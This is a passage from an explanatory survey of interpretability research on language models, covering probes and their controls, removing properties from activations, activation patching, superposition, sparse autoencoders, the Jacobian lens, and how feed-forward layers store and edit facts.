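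In a test of whether a layer encodes a band's home city, the embedding of the band's name would be the natural baseline. A conditional probe would then measure only the information about the city that the layer adds to what can be predicted from the spelling of the name.

### Predicting activations from properties

Scores from two probes are hard to compare. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on wav2vec2, a transformer trained on recorded speech. A probe on the best layer for identifying speakers reached 94.5% accuracy, averaged over speakers, while the best layer for speech sounds gave 70.3%. This gap doesn't show that the model's activations are more about speakers than about sounds, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers.

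Shen and colleagues therefore reverse the direction. Their "encoding probe" takes known properties of the input and predicts the activations from them, by linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Neuroscientists use the same approach to predict brain activity from features of a stimulus. For BERT, the properties include syntax (part of speech, grammatical relation, position in the sentence and so on) and the identity of the word, for which they use 100 numbers from a separate table of word vectors. Speech models also get sound measurements, speech sounds and speaker identity. The measure is the share of the variation in the activations, on held-out data, that the regression fails to explain:

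unexplained variance = squared prediction errors ÷ total squared variation around the mean

They then leave out one group of properties, fit the regression again and see how much the unexplained share rises. If it rose from 0.60 to 0.63 without syntax and to 0.70 without word identity (invented figures), word identity would add more than syntax to what the other properties explain.

In the original wav2vec2, speaker identity contributed less to the activations than either speech sounds or sound measurements did, despite the 94.5% score. In a version retrained to identify speakers, the top layers consisted of little except speaker identity. A conventional probe could still read speech sounds from these layers at well above the baseline, although leaving speech sounds out of the regression hardly changed the result. A property can be easy to read and still account for very little of the activations,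 because a probe needs only one reliable direction among hundreds.

In BERT, syntax and word identity each made a separate contribution, which counts against the suspicion that probes for syntax merely detect which words are present. Word identity contributed more, but that ranking is uncertain because a property described in more detail tends to look more important. In wav2vec2, cutting the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57% of its original size. Shen and colleagues therefore put more trust in comparisons of the same property across models. They tested 12- and 24-layer models, mostly well-known ones from several years ago, so the results may not carry over to current chat models.

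The encoding probe also cannot show which properties a model uses. A property that explains 1% of the variation in the model's representations might determine the output even when another that explains half of it has no effect.

### Properties that the task never needed

To study why a network would carry information that it does not use, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to read two sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the decision. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, and then probed both for the tense of new sentences.

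One network scored 82.8% when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when tense had varied. Guessing would give 50%. The results were similar for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

Much of the information came from the word vectors, which others had already trained on ordinary text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the scores for tense fell to about 63%, but they were again nearly the same whether or not tense had varied. In an artificial task, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the experimenters inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe detected the "c" far better than chance, though less accurately when the network had fewer numbers to represent the string.

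These networks were small and older than transformers, and they had one narrow task. Tense was useless to them, but a large language model trains on so many kinds of text that almost any property will help it predict some token. At any one point in a reply, though, most of what its activations contain may not affect the next word. If a probe can detect a band's home city while the model is writing about the drummer's divorce, the city probably hasn't affected the sentence.

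### Removing a property

Harding's test of use requires a way to remove a property from the activations. The method that researchers have used most in this line of work is iterative nullspace projection, from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. They train a linear probe for the property and then delete from every activation vector the part that the probe reads. If x is the vector and w the probe's weights, the step is

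new x = x − (w·x ÷ w·w) w

With x = (2, 1) and w = (3, 4), w·x is 10 and w·w is 25. We subtract 10/25 × (3, 4) from x, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), and the probe's total is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. The total becomes 0 for every input, so this probe is useless. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the experimenters train one, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing.

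Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of this procedure to a table of word vectors to remove the difference between words with male and female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network could still do so with 85.0% accuracy. In *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara describe the method as removing information completely, but the nonlinear network's result shows that it can leave information that a linear classifier can't detect. If a model behaves the same after the procedure, its later layers may still be using the property nonlinearly.

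Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used the procedure to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed each property from the last layer, whose vectors have 768 numbers, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time, a high figure because the word was visible in the input in this experiment. As a control, they separately removed as many random directions as they had removed for each property.

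| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Part of speech is the clearest example of a property that BERT uses, since removing it did far more harm than removing random directions. A probe could easily read phrase boundaries, but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties tested, how well a probe could read a property barely correlated with how much BERT relied on it, though six is a small sample.

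The result for phrase boundaries also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's own training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when the word is hidden, and not at all when it is visible.

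The last row of the table shows how an intervention can mislead. Removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 of 768 directions, which could leave almost nothing else intact. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions was nearly as destructive, lowering it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues also gave the true label back to the damaged model and retrained the output stage. This restored, or more than restored, accuracy for part of speech, but accuracy for grammatical relations reached only 73.8%, so the procedure had removed other information too. They still conclude that grammatical relations matter for word prediction. They may well be right, but the difference between 7.1% and 12.3% is weak evidence for it.

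Repeated projection causes part of the trouble. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that every projection shortens the vectors, which would eventually shrink to zero. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) instead removes a single direction, the one between the averages of the two groups. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the older method, and it changed the similarities between unrelated words less. Removing a single direction is therefore the better choice for an experimenter who wants to attribute a change in behaviour to one property.

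### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, saves an activation from the first run, and inserts it at the same place in the second. For example, a good model would continue "The band Pulp comes from the city of" with "Sheffield" and "The band Oasis comes from the city of" with "Manchester". The experimenter replaces the running vector at "Oasis" after layer 15 with the one saved at "Pulp" after the same layer, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and looks at the prediction.

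She can measure the patch's effect with D, the log probability of "Sheffield" minus the log probability of "Manchester". Suppose that D is 4 in the Pulp run, −4 in the Oasis run, and 2 in the patched run. The patch has then raised D by 6, which is 75% of the difference between the Oasis and Pulp runs. She can repeat this at each layer and token position to find where a patch changes the city. If patches at the name work in the early layers and patches at the last word work in the late ones, that would suggest that attention carries the information from the name to the last word in the layers between.

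The patch shows that the vector contains something that affects the answer, but Pulp and Oasis differ in much more than their home city. Anything the model has computed about Pulp comes with the new vector and might be responsible for the change. Researchers can narrow down the cause by using pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect, or by moving only the part of the vector that a probe has linked to the property. Rocchetti and Ferrara describe experiments of the second kind with sentences such as "The cat that chased the dog is sleeping". The experimenters hide the verb and shift the activation at "cat" along the directions for singular and plural. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", it was using grammatical number to choose the verb.

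Patching can also put a model into a state that no real sentence would produce. In the patched run, layer 16 receives a vector about Pulp, but the later positions have already collected information about Oasis in layers 1 to 15. This mixture never occurred in training, so the way the layers above respond to it may be weak evidence of how they normally work. Setting activations to zero or pushing them very far along one direction carries the same risk, often a greater one. A change in the output could then result from a general disruption of the model's processing. Experimenters can guard against this by making random changes of the same size and by checking that the model still writes coherent text.

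If a patch leaves the answer unchanged, the model may still use the information. It may encode the city in two places, either of which is enough to produce the answer, so patching only one has no effect.

### Probes in recent models

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines patching with control tasks in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The study takes activations from a model's written step-by-step reasoning and patches them into runs where the model answers directly. Only some patches recover the correct answer, and the study uses probes to predict which ones will. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting their position.

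To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled data. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a successful activation above a failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. This control adapts the random word tags of 2019 to the shortcut available in this experiment.

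Even with good controls, a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a linear probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and again by their effect on the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that both the probe and the model rely on flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Deleting the same number of features that only the probe relies on flipped it in 6% of cases, and deleting random features flipped it in 1%. The team counted only interventions that left the text coherent, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the flips. The probe relied mostly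 on features that had little effect on the model's answers, which the team could not have learned from the probe's weights alone.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe had perfect accuracy at every layer, but some layers mattered more than others to the model's behaviour. At one "hub" layer, a probe restricted to a single direction was also perfect, and changing the activations along that direction had the intended effect. In BAGEL, the full probe was almost perfect at every layer, and a probe restricted to a single direction at the hub had 72.9% accuracy, well above chance. Yet changing the activations along that direction, or along several at once, never produced the intended selective effect.

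Researchers currently use probes to decide where to intervene. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends using probes to scan many layers with little compute, then running control tasks and causal tests before concluding that a model uses what a probe reads. The comparison of Chameleon and BAGEL similarly suggests intervening first at the layers where a single direction is informative. In Chameleon, this would have led researchers to a layer where the intervention works, but in BAGEL to one where it does not.

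## In what form are concepts held in a model's activations?

Tiwari and colleagues could tell which information affected Gemma's answers because they had first split its activations into features. Looking at one neuron at a time would have been simpler, but many neurons in large language models are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron in a language model is one entry in the long list of numbers inside a feed-forward layer. If one neuron were high only for bands and another only for cities, a researcher could read that information directly from the list. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier in which many neurons in the early layers respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

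### Directions instead of neurons

The main alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. A model represents a feature by adding some amount of that feature's direction to a vector, so the vector at "Oasis" might be 0.9 times a "band" direction plus 0.7 times a "Manchester" direction plus many other terms. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings. If we take the vector for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", the result is close to the vector for "queen".

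A model may need many layers of complicated computation to work out that a passage is about Manchester. Only the last step has to be linear, when the model records the result by adding a multiple of one vector to its activations. This format suits the architecture because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, and a weighted sum can detect that vector's direction in one step.

The individual entries of the running vector have no special meaning. Ignoring some details of how models rescale their vectors, we could rotate every running vector and adjust the weights that write and read it to compensate, and the model would behave as before, but with different numbers in the entries. In feed-forward layers, by contrast, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which can lead training to align features with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggest that features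 often fail to align because there are more of them than there are neurons.

The number of features depends on what counts as one, and Elhage and colleagues could not find a definition they were happy with. They thought it would be too broad to call any function of the input a feature. Counting only properties that people understand would exclude too much, since a network that predicts protein structure might detect something chemists have no name for. They settled on defining a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

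### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition, the holding of more features than there are dimensions, is easiest to see with three features in a plane. Suppose they are "about Manchester", "about football" and "legal language", and that their directions point 120 degrees apart:

Manchester = (1, 0), football = (−0.5, 0.87), law = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, we multiply the vector by the feature's direction entry by entry and add up the results. If the vector is one of the three feature directions, the reading is 1 for that feature and cos 120°, or −0.5, for each of the other two. These unwanted readings are the interference. The next step sets negative readings to zero, as the nonlinear function in a feed-forward layer does.

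| Features present | Readings (Manchester, football, law) | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Manchester and football | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is present, it is read exactly. When two are present, each is read at half strength, and when all three are present, their directions cancel and none can be read. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

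Suppose three features share two dimensions, and each is present at 5% of positions, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide at only 0.7% of positions, and the average squared error is about 0.004. Giving two features a dimension each, dropping the third and always estimating it as its average would produce an error of 0.0475, about twelve times as much. If each feature is present half the time, the error is 0.56 with sharing and 0.25 with one feature dropped, so dropping one is better.

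Real models have far more dimensions than a plane. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically interfere by about 1/64. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. The small interferences still add up when many features are present at once, so it still matters that each feature is rarely present.

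### What the toy models did

This arithmetic shows that superposition would pay. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find it. They generated artificial inputs x in which each entry stood for a feature. An entry was zero with a fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A tiny network squeezed the entries into a shorter vector h and tried to recover them:

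h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The loss was the squared difference between x and x′, with some features weighted more than others.

In one experiment, the network had to fit 20 features into 5 numbers. Without the ReLU, it stored only the five most important features, one dimension each, no matter how rarely features were present. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were usually present. As features became rarer, it began to store more than five, at first by putting pairs of the less important ones in exactly opposite directions. Opposite features interfere by −1, and the ReLU removes this interference completely unless both are present.

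The switch was abrupt. With two features and a single number, the network could ignore one feature, ignore the other or store them as opposites, and small changes in rarity or importance made the best solution jump from one option to another. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a phase change in physics. They also measured what share of a dimension each feature got:

share = (length of its direction)² ÷ sum of squared readings of all features along that direction

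Each feature in the triangle gets 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, of a dimension, and each feature in an opposite pair gets half. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features' shares clustered around fractions like these, and the features were arranged at the corners of triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

When features tended to occur together, the network made their directions perpendicular if it could. It tended to put features that never occurred together in opposite directions. If language models do the same, that would help explain why polysemantic neurons respond to such strange mixtures of topics, since unrelated topics can share space with the least interference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained similar networks on 1,000 features and found that more frequent features tended to have longer vectors. Most lengths were close to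 either 0 or 1, so the networks mostly either stored a feature or left it out.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks, and they suspected that some of the tidy geometry was specific to their toy model. They could also check their results against a list of the toy model's true features, which nobody has for a language model.

### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

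If a model's activations are sums of a few features from a large set, we can try to work backwards from the sums. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x, computes a long list f of feature values, and rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, one direction per feature. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

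The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the sum of the feature values, scaled by λ. The triangle shows why the penalty is needed. The vector (0.5, 0.87) equals 1 × Manchester + 1 × football. Since the three directions sum to zero, it also equals 2 × Manchester + 2 × football + 1 × law. Both have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second.

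The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate feature values. If a vector consists of one feature with a true value of 1, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder's estimate is 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 for λ = 0.2. Some later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest values.

The features in a trained dictionary have no labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which its value is highest, and a person or another language model describes what those passages share. The label is a guess, which researchers can check by testing whether it predicts the feature's value on new text. They can also check it with the kind of intervention Harding proposed. If a feature is labeled "Manchester", raising its value should make the model mention Manchester, and lowering it should remove Manchester from the output.

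In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. This result supports labeling it a Golden Gate Bridge feature, but it is weaker evidence of the feature's ordinary role because the setting was so extreme.

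### How good are the dictionaries?

Even large dictionaries leave much of the activations unexplained. Templeton and colleagues reported that theirs accounted for at least 65% of the variance. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the original activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. An explanation based on such features may therefore leave out part of what the model used.

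The list of features also changes with the size of the dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, but three in a larger dictionary, which divided up the same kind of text. A general feature can also fail to activate on some of the cases its label covers. Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a feature for words beginning with "s" that did not activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" also encoded its first letter. Anyone relying on the first feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model had not encoded the letter.

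Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the dictionaries' random starting weights. Only 30% of the features matched across runs. If the dictionaries listed the concepts the model uses, we would expect many more of their features to match.

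*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested the features' practical value by comparing classifiers built on them with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. Some versions of the datasets had few examples or wrong labels, conditions in which features ought to help most. The paper found that the features had no consistent advantage over the simpler methods.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders accept most of these results but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) state their position in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find what a researcher already thought to look for. Comparisons on known properties therefore favour probes. Splitting is less of a problem if concepts come at several levels of detail,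 as "animal", "dog" and "spaniel" do. Paulo and Belrose themselves regard a dictionary as a useful way to break up activations, but not as a complete or unique list of the model's features.

This defence of the tool is reasonable, but it requires dropping the strongest claim once made for it. A concept missing from the dictionary may still be in the model, just as a concept that a probe fails to detect may be.

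### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts do not fit on a single line. If a model stored the days of the week as positions along one direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends even though they are adjacent days. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several models arrange the days in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and do the same with the months. If the seven days are evenly spaced, moving forward one day is a turn of about 51 degrees, and moving forward two is about 103. When the researchers moved the activation to another day's place on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models tended to change their answers to questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" to match.

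An autoencoder could still reproduce the circle's seven points by giving each day its own feature, but the list of features would not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, information the model needs for the calculation. Elhage and colleagues had allowed for nonlinear representations but expected them to be inefficient, and noted that one can often redescribe them as linear with more exotic features. The circle is compatible with a loose version of the hypothesis, in which concepts occupy small sets of directions, but it counts against the assumption that a concept always corresponds to a single direction.

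### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

Autoencoders learn the features that best rebuild the activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead looked for directions that make a model likely to produce a given word, either now or later in the text. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the running vector at one layer would alter the running vector after the last layer, at the same position and all later ones. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. In one text it reflects both the model's general readiness to say a word and whatever the model happens to be doing with the idea there, so they average the tables over positions and over 1,000 texts. With J as the average for a layer and W_U as the model's final matrix, the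 reading of an activation h is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U × normalised(J × h))

The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each token also has its own direction at each layer, so the directions in this dictionary are labeled from the start. The logit lens, an older tool, leaves out J and works poorly in earlier layers, where the model uses different directions from those at the final layer.

The J-space is the set of vectors formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these token directions, usually no more than 25. It shares its neurons with everything else the model computes, as the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache stress in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, so it is not a separate compartment of the model. The J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. It carried recognisable content from about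 a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end, where the lens switched to showing the next token.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest of the vector alone, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "spider" swap might work only because that direction already contains some "8", so they also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, as expected if the model computes the answer from that concept.

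The strongest evidence comes from comparing the J-space part of a concept's representation with the rest. The team measured the representation by another method, split it into these two parts, and swapped each separately. In one test the model had to name an item it had been told to think of, and in the other it had to answer two-step questions.

| What they swapped | Naming an item: target among the top five outputs | Two-step question: target answer ranked first |
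|---|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder made up about 93% of the concept's variance in the naming test and at least 85% in the two-step test. The J-space's success in the naming test follows partly from its construction, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output. That construction does not guarantee the two-step result, where the model never outputs the swapped concept.

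Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the experimenters swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, although the lens had shown "Spanish" in that task too.

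Removing the ten strongest token directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but barely affected performance on grammar judgements and multiple-choice questions. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words, fell below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. The results therefore only partly support Anthropic's summary, which lists the recall of simple facts among the things that do not need the J-space.

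It is also uncertain how much the J-space holds at once. The team found about 25 token directions active at a time, but Dehaene and Naccache point out that several may belong to one idea. When the model processed lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer.

Most of this evidence comes from a company studying its own models, but in the published commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating some of the findings on a model with open weights. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* is persuaded by the central claim about the model's internal workings, and treats the comparison with human consciousness as a separate claim. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that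 the J-spaces of language and vision models approximately match after a rotation, which would be surprising if the lens only picked up quirks of one model.

In the most telling experiment on what a model encodes, the model continued a passage that had line breaks at a regular width. It broke its own lines at roughly the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties made no difference to where the lines broke. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear in the lens. It answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from F to S.

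The model encoded and used the length in all three cases, but only the questions put it in a form the model could report. A model can therefore act on information that it cannot, at that moment, put into words. When the lens shows nothing, it is much less safe to infer that the model could not report the concept, because the lens has directions only for concepts that are a single token. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not show up at all.

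## How do a model's weights produce a fact from a name?

When Claude answered the question about the animal that spins webs, the concept "spider" had to come from its weights. Similarly, a model that continues "Oasis comes from the city of" with "Manchester" gets the band's name from the prompt but has to get the city from its weights. Most research on how this happens starts with the feed-forward layers.

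### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe what a feed-forward layer does with its two matrices as a kind of lookup. Each row of the first matrix is a key k_i, and the matching row of the second is a value v_i. For a running vector x, and leaving out some constants, the layer's output is

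output = Σ f(k_i·x) v_i

Here f sets negative numbers to zero. The coefficient f(k_i·x) is the activation of one neuron. It measures how well x matches key i and determines how much of value i the layer adds to the running vector.

Suppose x has only two numbers. The first is 1 for every band, and the second is positive for Oasis and negative for the Beatles. The layer has two keys, k₁ = (1, 2) and k₂ = (1, −2), with values v₁ = (2, 0) and v₂ = (0, 2). Suppose also that increasing the first number of the output makes "Manchester" more likely, and increasing the second makes "Liverpool" more likely.

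| Name | x | k₁·x and k₂·x | Coefficients | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | (1, 1) | 3 and −1 | 3 and 0 | (6, 0) |
| The Beatles | (1, −1) | −1 and 3 | 0 and 3 | (0, 6) |
| A band that earlier layers have barely identified | (1, 0.2) | 1.4 and 0.6 | 1.4 and 0.6 | (2.8, 1.2) |

For Oasis only one key matches, and the layer behaves like a lookup table. For the obscure band both keys match a little, and the output is a mixture. (Many newer models also multiply each coefficient by another weighted sum of the input, but the output is still a sum of values.)

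Geva and colleagues studied what real keys match in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They randomly sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 pieces of training text with the highest coefficient for each, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in layer 1 matched text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 matched military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 matched text about television shows. Patterns of wording were more common in the lower layers, and patterns of topic were more common in the upper ones.

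The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's final matrix to find the token it scored highest. In the upper layers, this was the token that followed the key's best-matching text in up to 3.5% of cases. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but most values still did not contain the next word. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-scoring token was not the top token of any individual value. So even if the feed-forward layers hold the facts, each fact probably comes from a sum of hundreds of values rather than from a single key and its value.

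These results are compatible with the finding that many neurons respond to unrelated things. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, and the experiment looked only at each key's 25 best matches. Some researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too early. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes that position.

### From the name to the answer

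The formula describes one layer at one position, but answering a question about a name takes several layers and more than one position. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises earlier work's account of this process. The example here is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with each name treated as one token for simplicity.

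Early attention layers carry information from "Angela" to the position of "Merkel". A position can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the last token of a name is the first position where the whole name is available.

Feed-forward layers in the early and middle part of the model then add attributes of the person to the vector at "Merkel". These might include that she is German, a politician and a former chancellor. In a prompt that began "Angela Merkel's mother tongue", the model would have to compute this vector without using the words after "Merkel", so it could not add only the attribute needed to complete the prompt.

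Meanwhile, information about the relation ("mother tongue") reaches the last position, "is". Attention heads at that position compute a query that matches the enriched vector at "Merkel" and copy the relevant attribute from it. The remaining layers turn that attribute into a high score for "German".

For many relations, researchers can approximate the read-out with a single linear transformation, which is some evidence for this last step. If they apply the transformation for "mother tongue" to the vector at the end of a name, they get something close to the vector for the right language. When the relation comes after the name, feed-forward layers further up can also do some of the enrichment at the positions of the relation and the last token.

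### Causal tracing

Much of this account goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses three runs of the model. The first is an ordinary run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model continues with "Seattle". In the next run, the experimenters add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about. In the last run they add the same noise, but at one layer and position they put back the vector from the ordinary run. The effect of that vector is

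effect = probability of "Seattle" with noise and the restored vector − probability with noise alone

If noise cuts the probability from 0.92 to 0.001 and restoring one vector raises it to 0.40, that vector has an effect of about 0.4. The experimenters repeat this for every layer and position.

In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring just the vector at the last token of the name, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to output the answer there.

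Meng and colleagues then repeated the test while keeping the feed-forward outputs at the name's tokens at their noisy values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring those in higher layers still worked almost as well as before. Keeping the attention outputs noisy instead made no comparable difference. So the model had identified the Space Needle in the low layers but still needed the middle feed-forward layers to produce "Seattle". Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of those middle layers could store any fact equally well.

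*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applied causal tracing to models that take spoken prompts and found weaker but detectable signs of the same localisation.

### Rewriting one fact

Causal tracing measures activations. To test whether the weights of one feed-forward layer hold a fact, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite the fact there using rank-one model editing (ROME). ROME changes only W, the layer's second matrix, which holds the values.

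Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. The editors run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the coefficients the layer computes at the last token. They call this whole list of coefficients the key, k* (for Geva and colleagues, a key was one row of the first matrix). They then search for a vector v* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer output it at that position, while changing its descriptions of what the Space Needle is as little as possible. The new matrix must turn k* into v*:

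new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the output the editors want and the layer's current output. C summarises the coefficients that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the change along directions that many other inputs use. The update is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which is what "rank one" means. This pattern is so unusual in weight changes that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to work out which layer somebody has edited.

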